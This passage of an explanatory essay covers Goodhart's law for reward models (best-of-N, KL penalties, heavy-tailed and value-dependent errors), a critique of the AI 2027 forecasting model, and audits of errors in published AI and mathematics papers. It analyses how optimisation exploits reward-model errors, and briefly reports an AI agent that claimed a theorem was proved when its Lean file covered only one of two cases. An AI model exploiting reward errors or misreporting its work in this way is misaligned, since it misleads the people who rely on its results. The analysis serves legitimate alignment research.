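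The assumption of light-tailed errors therefore has a breakdown point of zero, because with enough optimization, even a tiny share of heavy-tailed errors brings the expected value back to average. But this can take a lot of optimization. In this example, only about one output in two billion scores 8 or more, so best-of-N with a few dozen samples will almost never find one. Gui and colleagues prove that if two measures differ only in the top fraction δ of their scores, best-of-N gives results that differ by at most Nδ times the range of possible values. A training process that searches directly for high scores lacks this protection.

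### Training with a KL penalty

Developers often use the reward model to train a language model instead of picking from its outputs. To stop the trained model from exploiting errors in the scores, they subtract a penalty proportional to its KL divergence from the original (base) model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether this penalty works.

They proved that if the reward has a heavy tail under the base model, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. For example, suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, and a policy copies the base model except that, one time in 100,000, it produces an output whose error exceeds a million. This raises the average reward by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0004 bits. If the errors were normal with standard deviation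 1, the same increase would require a KL divergence of at least 72 bits.

The same tiny divergence allows almost no improvement in the true value. If that value is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, its average can rise by at most 0.024. This part of the argument doesn't require the error to be independent of the true value.

If the true value V and the reward model's error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty makes the expected value grow without limit. Under a penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each output's original probability by a number proportional to e^(U/β), where U = V + X is the reward model's score. This number equals e^(V/β) × e^(X/β), and because V and X are independent, e^(X/β) has no effect on the distribution of V. If V is initially normal with mean 0 and variance 1, its average becomes 1/β,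 however noisy the reward model is.

An earlier version of these results, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, left out the condition that the value has no upper limit. It also said it could be impossible to tell a bad policy from the base model by watching its behavior. The wording was changed from "impossible" to "difficult" after a reader pointed out that extreme rewards would stand out as outliers during training.

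The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both grow, in which case the value might grow too.

Training with a KL penalty depends on the scores' actual values, whereas best-of-N depends only on how they rank the outputs. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) created heavy tails for their experiments by raising the size of each score to a power as high as the tenth and keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking but makes the largest scores enormous. They also proved that a limit on Rényi divergence, a relative of KL divergence that penalizes large increases in an output's probability more severely, keeps the reward bounded where a KL limit does not. A bounded reward can still be misleading.

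Capping the scores would also remove a heavy tail, but some true values are themselves heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would ignore huge gains and losses if its reward were capped.

### Testing reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. The Pythia-based model's scores were approximately normally distributed on 30,000 random token strings, as were Starling's on 16,000 texts from a chat model. The distribution of Starling's scores on random token strings was ambiguous.

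Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so they also searched for strings that Starling would score highly. The best one was so improbable that outputting it 1% of the time would add about 19 bits of KL divergence, and doing so would raise the average reward by only 0.026. A policy with the same divergence could instead draw every output from the highest-scoring 1 in 600,000.

These results are consistent with light tails, and Zhang and colleagues also report that open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. However, neither finding establishes how the tails behave far beyond the samples, and both describe the distribution of scores rather than the distribution of errors.

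Leo Gao and colleagues found that optimizing against small reward models eventually made outputs worse, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of the value. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the value, though they allow that the reward models in that study may have had heavier tails.

### When error depends on value

Independence was the least plausible assumption. One reader of the 2023 post gave the example of smiling faces, which usually indicate happy people, but not in a world with far more imitation faces than people. The errors there are large because the situation is unusual and bad.

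Harm doesn't even require a tail. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a model with three possible outputs.

| Output | Probability | Quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Exploit | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Reward and quality have a correlation of 0.88, but the rare exploit has the highest reward. Random outputs have an average quality of 0.74. Best-of-4 raises the average to 0.84, but it falls slightly below 0.74 by best-of-19 and to 0.47 by best-of-100.

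In 2023 one of the post's authors expected similar theorems to hold under a much weaker independence assumption. A later comment tested a natural candidate, in which the error averages zero and is light-tailed at every value, and found a counterexample. In the earlier case, value has variance 1 and error has variance 4. Removing the error from every output whose value is above 1 or below −1 makes the measure more accurate, but it lowers the expected value at a score of 10 from 2 to about 0.6. This happens because an output with a value of 10 is far rarer than a mediocre one with a large error.

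Both the comment and the 2024 paper give the limit of the expected value in this example as 0, but it is 1. Among outputs with values between −1 and 1, the error is still normal and independent of the value, so those with very high scores mostly have values near 1. The mistake doesn't affect the example's point that the expected value stops growing.

Selection becomes harmful when bad outputs have the more variable scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers right and wrong answers whose scores are both normal. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers have a larger standard deviation, best-of-N first helps and then hurts. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

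N = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

With means one point apart, N is about 7 if the standard deviations differ by 0.5, about 3,000 if they differ by 0.25, and about 5 × 10²¹ if they differ by 0.1. The reversal is certain in theory, but a modest change in the difference between the standard deviations can determine whether anyone would ever observe it.

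El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a more extreme case. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every value, but its tail is heavier for worse outputs. As the score rises, the expected value falls without limit.

Some kinds of dependence are harmless. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied value and error that are jointly normal with covariance c, which changes the slope to

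(var(V) + c) / (var(V) + var(X) + 2c).

With variances of 1 and 4, the slope is negative only if c is below −1. The score is then negatively correlated with value even among ordinary outputs, so nobody would choose it as a measure. Therefore, when score and value are jointly normal, a measure that works on ordinary outputs keeps working at any score. Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both tails are light, but their proof covers only the jointly normal case, and the example of right and wrong answers above is an exception to their conclusion.

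Real reward models seem to fail in this dependent way, though not often. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all on coding tasks, the top eighth of answers by score were worse than average. One model improved accuracy at best-of-2 but had lost 5.9 percentage points by best-of-32. Three others already did worse at best-of-2. One of these, Starling-7B, lost 16.5 points, although Kwa and colleagues had found that a Starling 7B model's scores were approximately normal.

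The spread of a model's highest scores did not help predict which combinations would benefit from a limit on N. The correctness of the highest-scoring answers predicted this very well, and so did the model's ordinary accuracy at ranking answers. Someone who wants to know whether a reward model is safe to optimize should therefore check its top-scoring outputs directly and not extrapolate beyond the number of samples checked.

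Goodhart's law does not hold for every imperfect measure, since independent normal errors are a counterexample, but it does hold under added conditions. Gains from optimization disappear if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail. Outputs can become worse than average only if the error depends on the value. A weaker version of the law says that outputs passing a high threshold score above their true value on average, and it requires only that the error be independent of the value and average zero. The claim that light-tailed errors make optimization safe also requires independence, which the errors of real reward models probably lack.

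## The AI 2027 timeline model: when the shape of a curve decides the date

Whether Goodhart's law does damage can depend on the shape of an error distribution far beyond the available samples. Forecasts that extend a trend have a similar weakness, because two curves can fit all the past data and then diverge.

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over coding in March 2027 and become superintelligent within the year. The group also published a forecasting model to show why 2027 was plausible. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model. The forecasters corrected the model, then replaced it, and their predicted dates became several years later. In November 2026 they moved their forecast back to 2027.

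### How the model worked

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, predicted when a leading company would have a superhuman coder. They defined this as an AI system that does coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer and is efficient enough that the company could run 30 copies for each of its human research engineers on 5% of its computing power.

Their simpler method extends a trend from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to do it. A system's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time. The longest horizon in March 2025 was 15 minutes. It had doubled about every seven and a half months since 2019, and apparently faster since 2024.

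The forecast depends on four main inputs:

- the starting horizon, fixed at 15 minutes;
- the horizon a superhuman coder would need, which Lifland put at 10 working years and Jurkovic at 1.5 working months;
- the time the first doubling takes, with a median of 4.5 months and an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9;
- the shape of the growth after that.

In the exponential version, every doubling takes the same amount of time. In the superexponential version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and in the subexponential version 10% more. Lifland gave these versions probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, and Jurkovic's were similar. The simulation also sped up progress to reflect AI's growing help with research, and made smaller adjustments for cost, speed and unreleased systems.

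### Why the curve reaches infinity

If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction a, then n doublings take

T + T(1 − a) + T(1 − a)² + … = T × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) / a.

However large n is, this total stays below T/a. With T at 4.5 months and a at 10%, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. Solving for the horizon H after t months gives

H = H₀ / (1 − at/T)^k,

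where H₀ is the starting horizon and k is about 6.6 when a is 10%. At 45 months, or December 2028 if the clock starts in March 2025, the formula divides by zero. When titotal put in the year 2030, it returned a complex number.

The 45 months do not depend on the starting horizon. The table shows how long each curve takes to reach a horizon of 10 working years (20,000 hours), leaving out AI's help with research and the smaller adjustments.

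| Starting horizon | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 55 months | 33 months |
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 second | 117 months | 42 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

Starting from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes adds more than 13 years to the exponential forecast but only 8 months to the superexponential one. The superexponential forecast depends far more on the percentage by which each doubling time shrinks than on the starting point.

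| Each doubling compared with the last | Years to reach 10 working years | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 14.0 | Early 2039 |
| Equally long | 6.1 | Spring 2031 |
| 5% shorter | 4.2 | Mid-2029 |
| 10% shorter | 3.1 | Spring 2028 |
| 15% shorter | 2.3 | Mid-2027 |

Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about which formula to use, rather than which numbers to put into it. The original simulation drew thousands of values for the first doubling time and the required horizon, but it allowed only three curve shapes and never varied the 10%. When Lifland made that percentage uncertain in May 2025, the median moved by only one month, probably because slower and faster curves roughly offset each other. The small shift is not evidence for or against this family of curves.

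According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which describes the replacement model, changing only the curve's shape in the original model from superexponential to exponential moved the arrival of a superhuman coder from January 2027 to September 2028. Both dates include the effect of AI's help and use the median for every other input.

### What titotal found

One problem turned out to be a coding error. In the simulation, AI multiplies the speed of software research by about 1.1 in 2025, rising to 8.5 (Lifland's median) when a superhuman coder arrives. Running the formula backwards, titotal got a multiplier of about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean that AI was slowing research down.

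titotal blamed the formula. The forecasters' reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, traced the problem to a bug. The code was supposed to interpolate the gain from AI, which goes from 0.1 to 7.5, but it interpolated the whole multiplier. Halfway to a superhuman coder, it gave √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06 when it should have given 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87. The model credited half of all progress to extra computing power, which AI's help did not speed up, so the overall pace at that point was 2.0 times normal instead of 1.4. Fixing the bug moved the median 9 months later.

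A chart on the *AI 2027* website also showed a curve that the model had not produced. Each doubling of the horizon was supposed to be 15% easier than the last, instead of 10%. The forecasters later found that the chart's code actually made each doubling of the horizon's logarithm 15% easier, which gives a different curve.

They also had a more complex method, which Lifland trusted more. It starts from the date when AI systems match the best humans on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, and adds time for skills the test doesn't measure. The write-up fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. titotal at first accused them of leaving this input out of the write-up, then withdrew the accusation because a table listed it. The forecasters agreed that they should have been clearer.

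An S-shaped curve levels off at a ceiling that is hard to estimate from early data. The forecasters assumed a ceiling of about 2.0 and a target score of 1.5, and reported that moving the ceiling by 0.25 changed the date by only about half a year. But that range stays above the target, and titotal pointed out that with a ceiling of 1.4, AI systems would never reach 1.5.

The most serious objection concerned the shape of the curve. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. The fits were almost equally good, but one curve predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible argument for ignoring some of the data or expecting the trend to change. These curves predicted a superhuman coder in anywhere from less than a year to ten years, or never.

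Reruns of the published code supported the point about structure. One reader set the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds and found that the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035, presumably because of the runs that weren't superexponential. titotal found that removing AI's help with research from the more complex method delayed Lifland's median by four years.

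### The defence of the curve

The forecasters paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes but stood by the superexponential curve. Their main argument is that an AI system better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, because its success rate would not fall below 80% at any length. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such a system is possible with a finite amount of computing power and research, growth must at some point become faster than exponential.

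They also argue that long tasks draw on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes. A system that can do a 1,000-year task has most of what it needs for a 2,000-year task, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may require new specialized knowledge.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that superhuman coding requires only a horizon longer than a person could manage in a lifetime, which an exponential can reach. The argument from infinity also concerns only the end of the curve, and growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before then. Lifland acknowledges this possibility but thinks it unlikely. So the argument supports the conclusion that growth eventually becomes superexponential, but not that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last from March 2025 onwards.

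Lifland later tried to estimate the percentage by judging how much harder some tasks are than others, without looking at what the answers implied for the model. Comparing tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks suggested that each doubling gets about 7% easier, while comparing weeks with years suggested 30%. These estimates imply that the percentage isn't constant, but Lifland found no better formula that was equally simple.

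The reply to the nanosecond test is more convincing. If the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable the system is, anyone who assumes a shorter starting horizon should also assume a longer first doubling. By the 10% rule, a system with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years to double it. The test therefore doesn't prove that the curve is absurd, but it does show that the date depends heavily on two numbers, T and a, one of which the forecasters simply chose.

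*Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* suggests that much of the dispute is about how closely a model has to match past data. The forecasters consider METR's data too sparse and noisy to determine the curve's shape. With the bug fixed, their superexponential curve fitted past data much better, but they attribute this largely to luck because they hadn't checked the fit before publishing.

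### How far the dates moved

Before the critique appeared, Lifland had revised the model in response to comments from another critic, Peter Johnson. The largest change, which shifted the simpler method's forecast by 13 months, allowed for diminishing returns. The original model had assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would keep improving twice as fast forever, even though improvements get harder to find.

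With Lifland's inputs, this revision moved the simpler method's median from August 2027 to February 2029, and fixing the bug moved it to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The replacement model of December 2025 moved the date further, to December 2031 with all inputs at their medians. This was five years later than in the original superexponential version. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those years to a smaller effect of AI on research before full automation, and about one year each to slower growth in computing power and staff, the need for computing power to run experiments, and revised inputs. Most of the change therefore came from structural assumptions other than the shape of the time-horizon curve.

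The shape of the curve still mattered in the new model. Its first milestone was an automated coder, a system that a company would keep even if it had to give up all its human programmers. With the inputs of Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, replacing the superexponential curve with an exponential one delayed this milestone by five years, to 2034. If the exponential curve doubled every four months, as the trend since 2024 suggested, the date was 2030.

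In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began relying less on time horizons, partly because people disagreed so much about the shape of the curve. It added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder would arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that it would have to reach 20, and that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubled every five months. Going from a gain of 1 to a gain of 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the same increase would take 18 months.

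So the curve's shape changes this forecast by 3 months, whereas it changed the time-horizon forecast by 36, because the shape matters less over four doublings than over sixteen. The uncertainty here comes mainly from the inputs. The same calculation gives 13 months with the uplift of about 4 that Anthropic employees reported, and 44 months with Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04.

All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But like the three Chinchilla methods, they weren't fully independent, because the same people chose the inputs for all of them. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple uplift calculation before settling on its inputs.

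### The forecast against events

By early 2026, progress was slower than in the scenario but faster than the corrected model had suggested. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this figure to 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

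Many other forecasts were later than the scenario's. Three professional forecasters consulted for the original model gave a median of 2033 for a superhuman coder. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and prediction markets with even odds of general AI by 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI named earlier dates, such as 2027 and 2028.

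METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's figure was only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

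Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Their August model had given this a probability of less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive. All of them now expect that AI will probably match the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown. They have not worked out why their model missed the acceleration.

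### What the outcome can settle

None of this makes the original derivation correct. The bug overstated how much AI would help with research at the halfway point, and later evidence suggests that the corrected models understated it. If so, the original dates were closer to the truth partly because one error offset another, much as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 happens to give the right answer. The original formula implied that AI slowed research down in 2022, so more accurate dates would not have justified keeping it.

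Fast progress is also weak evidence for the superexponential curve, because other curves predict it too. With the model's median inputs, the horizon after one year would be about 95 minutes on the exponential curve and 115 minutes on the superexponential one. Noisy measurements can hardly distinguish the two. After 20 months, the horizons would be about 5 and 12 hours, but an exponential curve with a slightly shorter doubling time could also reach 12 hours.

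METR's estimate has even less bearing on the 10% rule because it uses a general index of capabilities, and the argument from infinity applies only to time horizons. The forecasters don't expect such an index to speed up in the same way unless AI accelerates research. If METR is right, the growth is faster than exponential because AI is helping to build AI. That was the other source of acceleration in the original model, and we still don't know whether time horizons would speed up without it.

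The objection that 11 data points cannot determine the curve is therefore as strong as it was in June 2025. But some of the assumptions titotal preferred have matched later data poorly. titotal endorsed no forecast, but agreed with METR's choice of a plain exponential and argued for estimating the long-term trend because the recent speed-up might be temporary. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it grows from 15 minutes to 10 working years by late 2034, but if it doubles every four months, which is closer to what happened next, it gets there in 2030.

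titotal also advised people to make plans that would work under extreme uncertainty, and the forecasters agreed, adding that such plans have to allow for early dates. Rejecting a badly supported model that gives 2027 is not evidence for a later year. It leaves a wide range of dates, and 2027 was always within it.

When calculated correctly, the simpler method gives November 2029, not August 2027. The corrections also lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from 55% to about 30%. That still supported the broader claim that one could well arrive by then, and evidence from November 2026 has since strengthened it. It is undecided whether time horizons grow superexponentially without AI's help.

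## What audits of many papers show

We know about the faults in the eight cases because someone examined each argument closely and wrote about it. Such cases can't show how common errors are, or how often a conclusion holds despite one. To measure either, researchers have to check many papers that they didn't choose for their errors.

### Errors in published AI papers

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used a checker built on OpenAI's GPT-5 to examine a random sample of 2,500 papers from two leading machine learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and a journal, TMLR. The checker first looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, invalid proof steps and numbers that differ between text and table. In a second pass, it removed false alarms and marked the mistakes that might be substantive.

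The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99% of papers. About 54% of the mistakes were mathematical. It marked at least one mistake as possibly substantive in 24% of ICLR papers, 31% of NeurIPS papers and 36% of TMLR papers, about 27% overall. The NeurIPS average rose from 3.8 mistakes per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Recent NeurIPS papers include their appendices in the same file, so the checker has more to read, but the average also rose when Bianchi and colleagues checked only the first ten pages.

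To test the checker, they examined 316 flagged mistakes in 60 papers by hand, confirmed 263 (83%), and judged 86 to be substantive. They also planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If both rates held everywhere, the average paper would contain about 6.5 real mistakes (4.66 × 0.832 / 0.6).

But all 60 papers came from the 27% in which the checker had marked a possibly substantive mistake. The false-alarm rate could differ in the rest, and nobody examined those papers for serious errors the checker missed.

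The label "substantive" also covers much more than errors that change a conclusion. It includes anything likely to confuse a typical reader, such as one paper's claim that a dataset was 100 times its real size. The checker applied the label to only 62 of the 86 mistakes that people judged substantive. Bianchi and colleagues report that most of the mistakes leave the main conclusions unchanged, so the 27% figure is not an estimate of how many papers reach wrong conclusions, and they don't count those papers separately.

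In their examples, the consequences of errors vary widely. One paper included a theorem that its network always gives different graphs different representations. The network updates the number attached to each node, then pools the old and new numbers together. Suppose two graphs each have two unconnected nodes, numbered 0 and 2 in one graph and 1 and 3 in the other, and the update swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. The pool then contains 0, 1, 2 and 3 for both graphs, so they get the same representation and the theorem is false.

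A proof in a paper on optimal control compared a policy that always takes one particular action with a policy that picks at random from a continuous range. The proof assumed that the first policy was at most a fixed number of times as likely as the second to take any given action. No such number exists, because the random policy takes any exact action with probability zero, so three of the paper's four main theoretical results were left without valid proofs. Another paper had an equals sign where only "at most" is true, and left out an absolute value. Correcting both slips repaired the proof, so the theorem still holds.

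### Statements and proofs checked in Lean

When a language model reports an error in a proof, someone has to check the report, because it is another informal argument. In 2026, several groups used the proof assistant Lean instead of relying on such reports.

Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, formalised the main theorems of 50 papers from a top mathematics journal. Nine of the papers contained slips. Human reviewers caught two, and AI audits then found seven that omitted an assumption without which the theorem is false.

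Nearly all the slips were trivial. A theorem about random polynomials of degree n fails when n is 2, so it should assume that n is at least 3. Another omits the assumption that a certain set is nonempty. A third bounds a positive quantity above by a multiple of log ℓ, which is impossible when ℓ is 1. By October 2026 people had submitted valid Lean proofs for 40 of the 50 statements in their corrected form, so at least those 40 are true.

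This result is reassuring, but the sample was favourable. From 207 papers, Browning and colleagues started with the theorems that were easiest to state in Lean. They also checked only the statements, and a Lean proof that someone submits later need not follow the published proof.

She and Wang (2026), in *KAPPA*, checked the proofs as well. Their system uses AI agents to translate each step of a paper's own proof into Lean, so it can report a faulty step even when the theorem is true for another reason. They tested it on the pre-correction versions of three statistics papers with published corrections, and it found the known error in all three.

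The first paper measures the evidence that one forecaster is better than another. The measure works like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets that this forecaster is better. If neither is better, the gambler should have at most 1 unit on average, and the paper claimed that this holds no matter when the gambler stops.

The claim is false for forecasts made two or more steps ahead. Suppose a gambler with 1 unit has staked half of it at even odds on tomorrow's outcome, and today's outcome reveals what tomorrow's will be. If the bet is going to lose, the gambler stops today, before the loss counts, and has 1 unit. If it is going to win, the gambler waits and has 1.5. The average is (1 + 1.5)/2 = 1.25. The published correction counts the money only after every outstanding bet has been settled, which gives an average of (0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 1.

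The second paper proves a theorem about weighted averages of heavy-tailed variables. One step of the proof used an inequality in the wrong direction, but the theorem is true, and the authors published a correction with a new step. KAPPA suggested a shorter replacement. It also found seven problems that the correction doesn't mention. Most were missing conditions, but two secondary theorems were false as stated.

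The third paper claims that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method for drawing random samples from a distribution, converges slowly for a family of distributions whenever a parameter β is above 2. The proof needs a condition that, for this family, amounts to 2^(β−1) ≥ 3, so the proof works only if β is at least about 2.585. The authors replaced the 2 with a 3, and the claim stands as stated because 3^(β−1) ≥ 3 holds for every β above 2.

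She and Wang found no false alarms in these three papers. But they picked papers whose corrections they already knew, and they warn that their tests covered 42 results in all, too few to estimate error rates.

*ProofLoom*, which confirmed the fault in the AMSGrad proof, found errors at a much higher rate. Its agents formalized 33 developments, 22 of them from one optimization textbook, and found 28 faults affecting 22 of the 33. The table gives five examples.

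| Result | What was wrong | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness-aware minimization | The proof applies an assumption about noise at the wrong scale | The bound, under added conditions |
| PAGE | The number of steps is right only for the largest permitted step size | The bound for that step size |
| STORM | The last simplification drops a factor of √M | The same dependence on the number of steps, with the factor restored |
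| Two-stage gradient methods | The proof treats a candidate chosen for its good test result as if it had been fixed in advance | The whole guarantee, slightly strengthened |
| A textbook corollary | The formula drops a factor | The more general bound, at least in the counterexample |

Sharpness-aware minimization trains a network to have a low loss at its final parameters and everywhere nearby. A theorem supporting it assumes that adding random noise of scale ρ to the parameters doesn't lower the average loss, but the proof applies this assumption to noise of a smaller scale. *ProofLoom* gives a counterexample, a loss function with a value of 0.4 at the chosen point. Noise of scale 2 raises the average loss to about 0.473, as the theorem assumes, but noise of the smaller scale, about 0.75, lowers it to 0.382. Making the assumption at the smaller scale fixes this error. The proof also needs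 losses to lie between 0 and 1, which the paper doesn't state. Neither fault affects how well the training method works in practice.

In the two-stage methods, an algorithm produces several candidate solutions, estimates the gradient at each and keeps the one with the smallest estimate. The chosen candidate is more likely than the others to have a misleadingly small estimate. In *ProofLoom*'s example, the proof's formula limits the chance of a large error to 40%, but the chance for the chosen candidate is 44%. Bounding the largest error among all the candidates avoids the problem and gives a slightly better guarantee than the printed one.

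Only a few of the 28 faults that *ProofLoom* reports come with a run of the algorithm that violates the published guarantee. Most are gaps in a proof or formulas that don't match the algorithm. The high fault rate partly reflects a strict standard, which counts a missing factor as a fault even if correcting it wouldn't change how anyone uses the theorem.

The most demanding of these projects concerned MIP\* = RE, a theorem in quantum complexity theory. According to the theorem, a referee who questions two powerful but untrusted provers that share quantum entanglement can verify answers to problems as hard as deciding whether a program ever halts. The original proof relied on a test whose analysis had a gap, which also affected three other results. A weaker test later restored MIP\* = RE and one of the others.

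Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, formalized the proof that this weaker test works. They had to correct two conditions in the theorem. The printed version allowed a parameter k to be zero, and a typo had reduced its required size from 400md to md, where m is the number of variables and d is a limit on the degree. Several intermediate error bounds were also too small. For example, the proof carried an error forward unchanged through a step that adds to it. The final bound was loose enough to cover the corrected errors, so it holds as printed under the two stricter conditions.

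Lu and colleagues later improved the exponent in the bound from 1/40,000 to 1/8,192. Both versions are extremely weak numerically. Even with the improved exponent, a quantity must be below 2⁻⁸¹⁹² for its 8,192nd root to be below one half. But the theorem matters for its qualitative conclusion, and a complete Lean proof of MIP\* = RE now builds on it.

### When the critic is wrong

In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten AI-generated results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with Lean proofs. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of these results and found no confirmed error that mattered mathematically in any main result.

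One early review claimed such an error because a condition in a proof about repeated quantum games seemed to be the wrong way round. The paper put a bar over a symbol to indicate losing a round, but the software that extracted text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the reviewer read the symbol as winning. The objection was plausible for the altered formula, but the reviewer withdrew it because that formula wasn't in the paper. Bianchi and colleagues describe a similar false alarm, in which text extraction lost a square root and their checker flagged a correct formula.

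Formal checks can go wrong when the mathematics is translated into a formal language. The AI audits of the *Annals* theorems found mistakes in the Lean versions of 11 papers, although human reviewers had approved those versions. By comparison, the audits found missing assumptions in seven of the papers themselves. Browning and colleagues also report that FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 Lean statements, has needed 511 fixes for statements that didn't express the intended mathematics. When She and Wang asked an AI agent to check a paper in Lean without their system, the agent reported one theorem as proved although its Lean file covered only one of two cases.

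Sienicki and Sienicki separate confirmed errors from gaps, omitted details and steps that nobody has checked carefully enough. One reviewer asked for major revisions to a geometry chapter because its argument was too compressed to follow. That is a fair complaint about the written proof, but it is not evidence that the theorem is false.

### How corrections reach readers

Journals publish errata, often written by the original authors. Perlaza (2026), in *Corrections to "The Method of Gaps"*, withdrew the lemma that, given a trained model, its training examples all have the same probability distribution. The counterexample has two training examples, each either 0 or 1, and a model that records which of them are 1. If it records only the first, the first example must be 1 and the second 0, so their distributions differ.

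Two other lemmas and five theorems relied on the false lemma. Perlaza proved new versions that use averages over the training examples. They have the same form as the originals and no longer require the examples to be independent, so the corrected theory is more general.

Errata can be slow, however. The one for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo appeared seven years after the paper. Authors can revise a preprint much faster, but readers may still have the old version. *ProofLoom* found a wrong sign in the state update of an optimization method, in the first version of the preprint. A later version has the right sign, but anyone who implemented the method from the first version would get a different algorithm from the one in the proof.

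Alignment researchers often publish on forums, where they can correct a post within hours and put the correction where readers will see it. Wentworth and Lorell added a correction to their post on natural latents, and Turner put a warning on the explainer about power-seeking. But authors can also change a claim without saying so, and later readers then can't tell what an earlier reader was responding to.

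All these routes depend on the authors. Li (2025), in *A Case for a "Refutations and Critiques" Track in Statistics Journals*, wants a prominent place for outsiders to publish criticism, perhaps on a preprint server. Li credits the idea to Schaeffer and colleagues, who proposed it for machine learning in 2025 and argued that peer review had failed to keep out misleading and incorrect studies. Li thinks reforming peer review itself is probably impractical.

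Li's case rests on two published statistics papers. A proof in one assumes that two very long vectors must have a large inner product, but perpendicular vectors have an inner product of zero however long they are. A proof in the other has to bound the distance between an estimate and the truth, but it replaces that distance with the error of the best available network, which may be much smaller. Li sees no immediate way to fix this second proof. Li doesn't show that either paper's main theorem is false, so if the criticisms are right, both conclusions are undecided.

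A refutations track would need referees, because critics also make mistakes, as the lost bar shows. Careful referees are already scarce. Automated checking could also produce far more criticism than anyone can read. Bianchi and colleagues' checker costs less than $0.50 per paper and flags several mistakes in nearly every one. A track that rewarded critics for the number of errors they found would fill up with missing conditions like those in the *Annals*. A track would be more useful if critics had to say whether the main conclusion still stands and give the authors a chance to reply.

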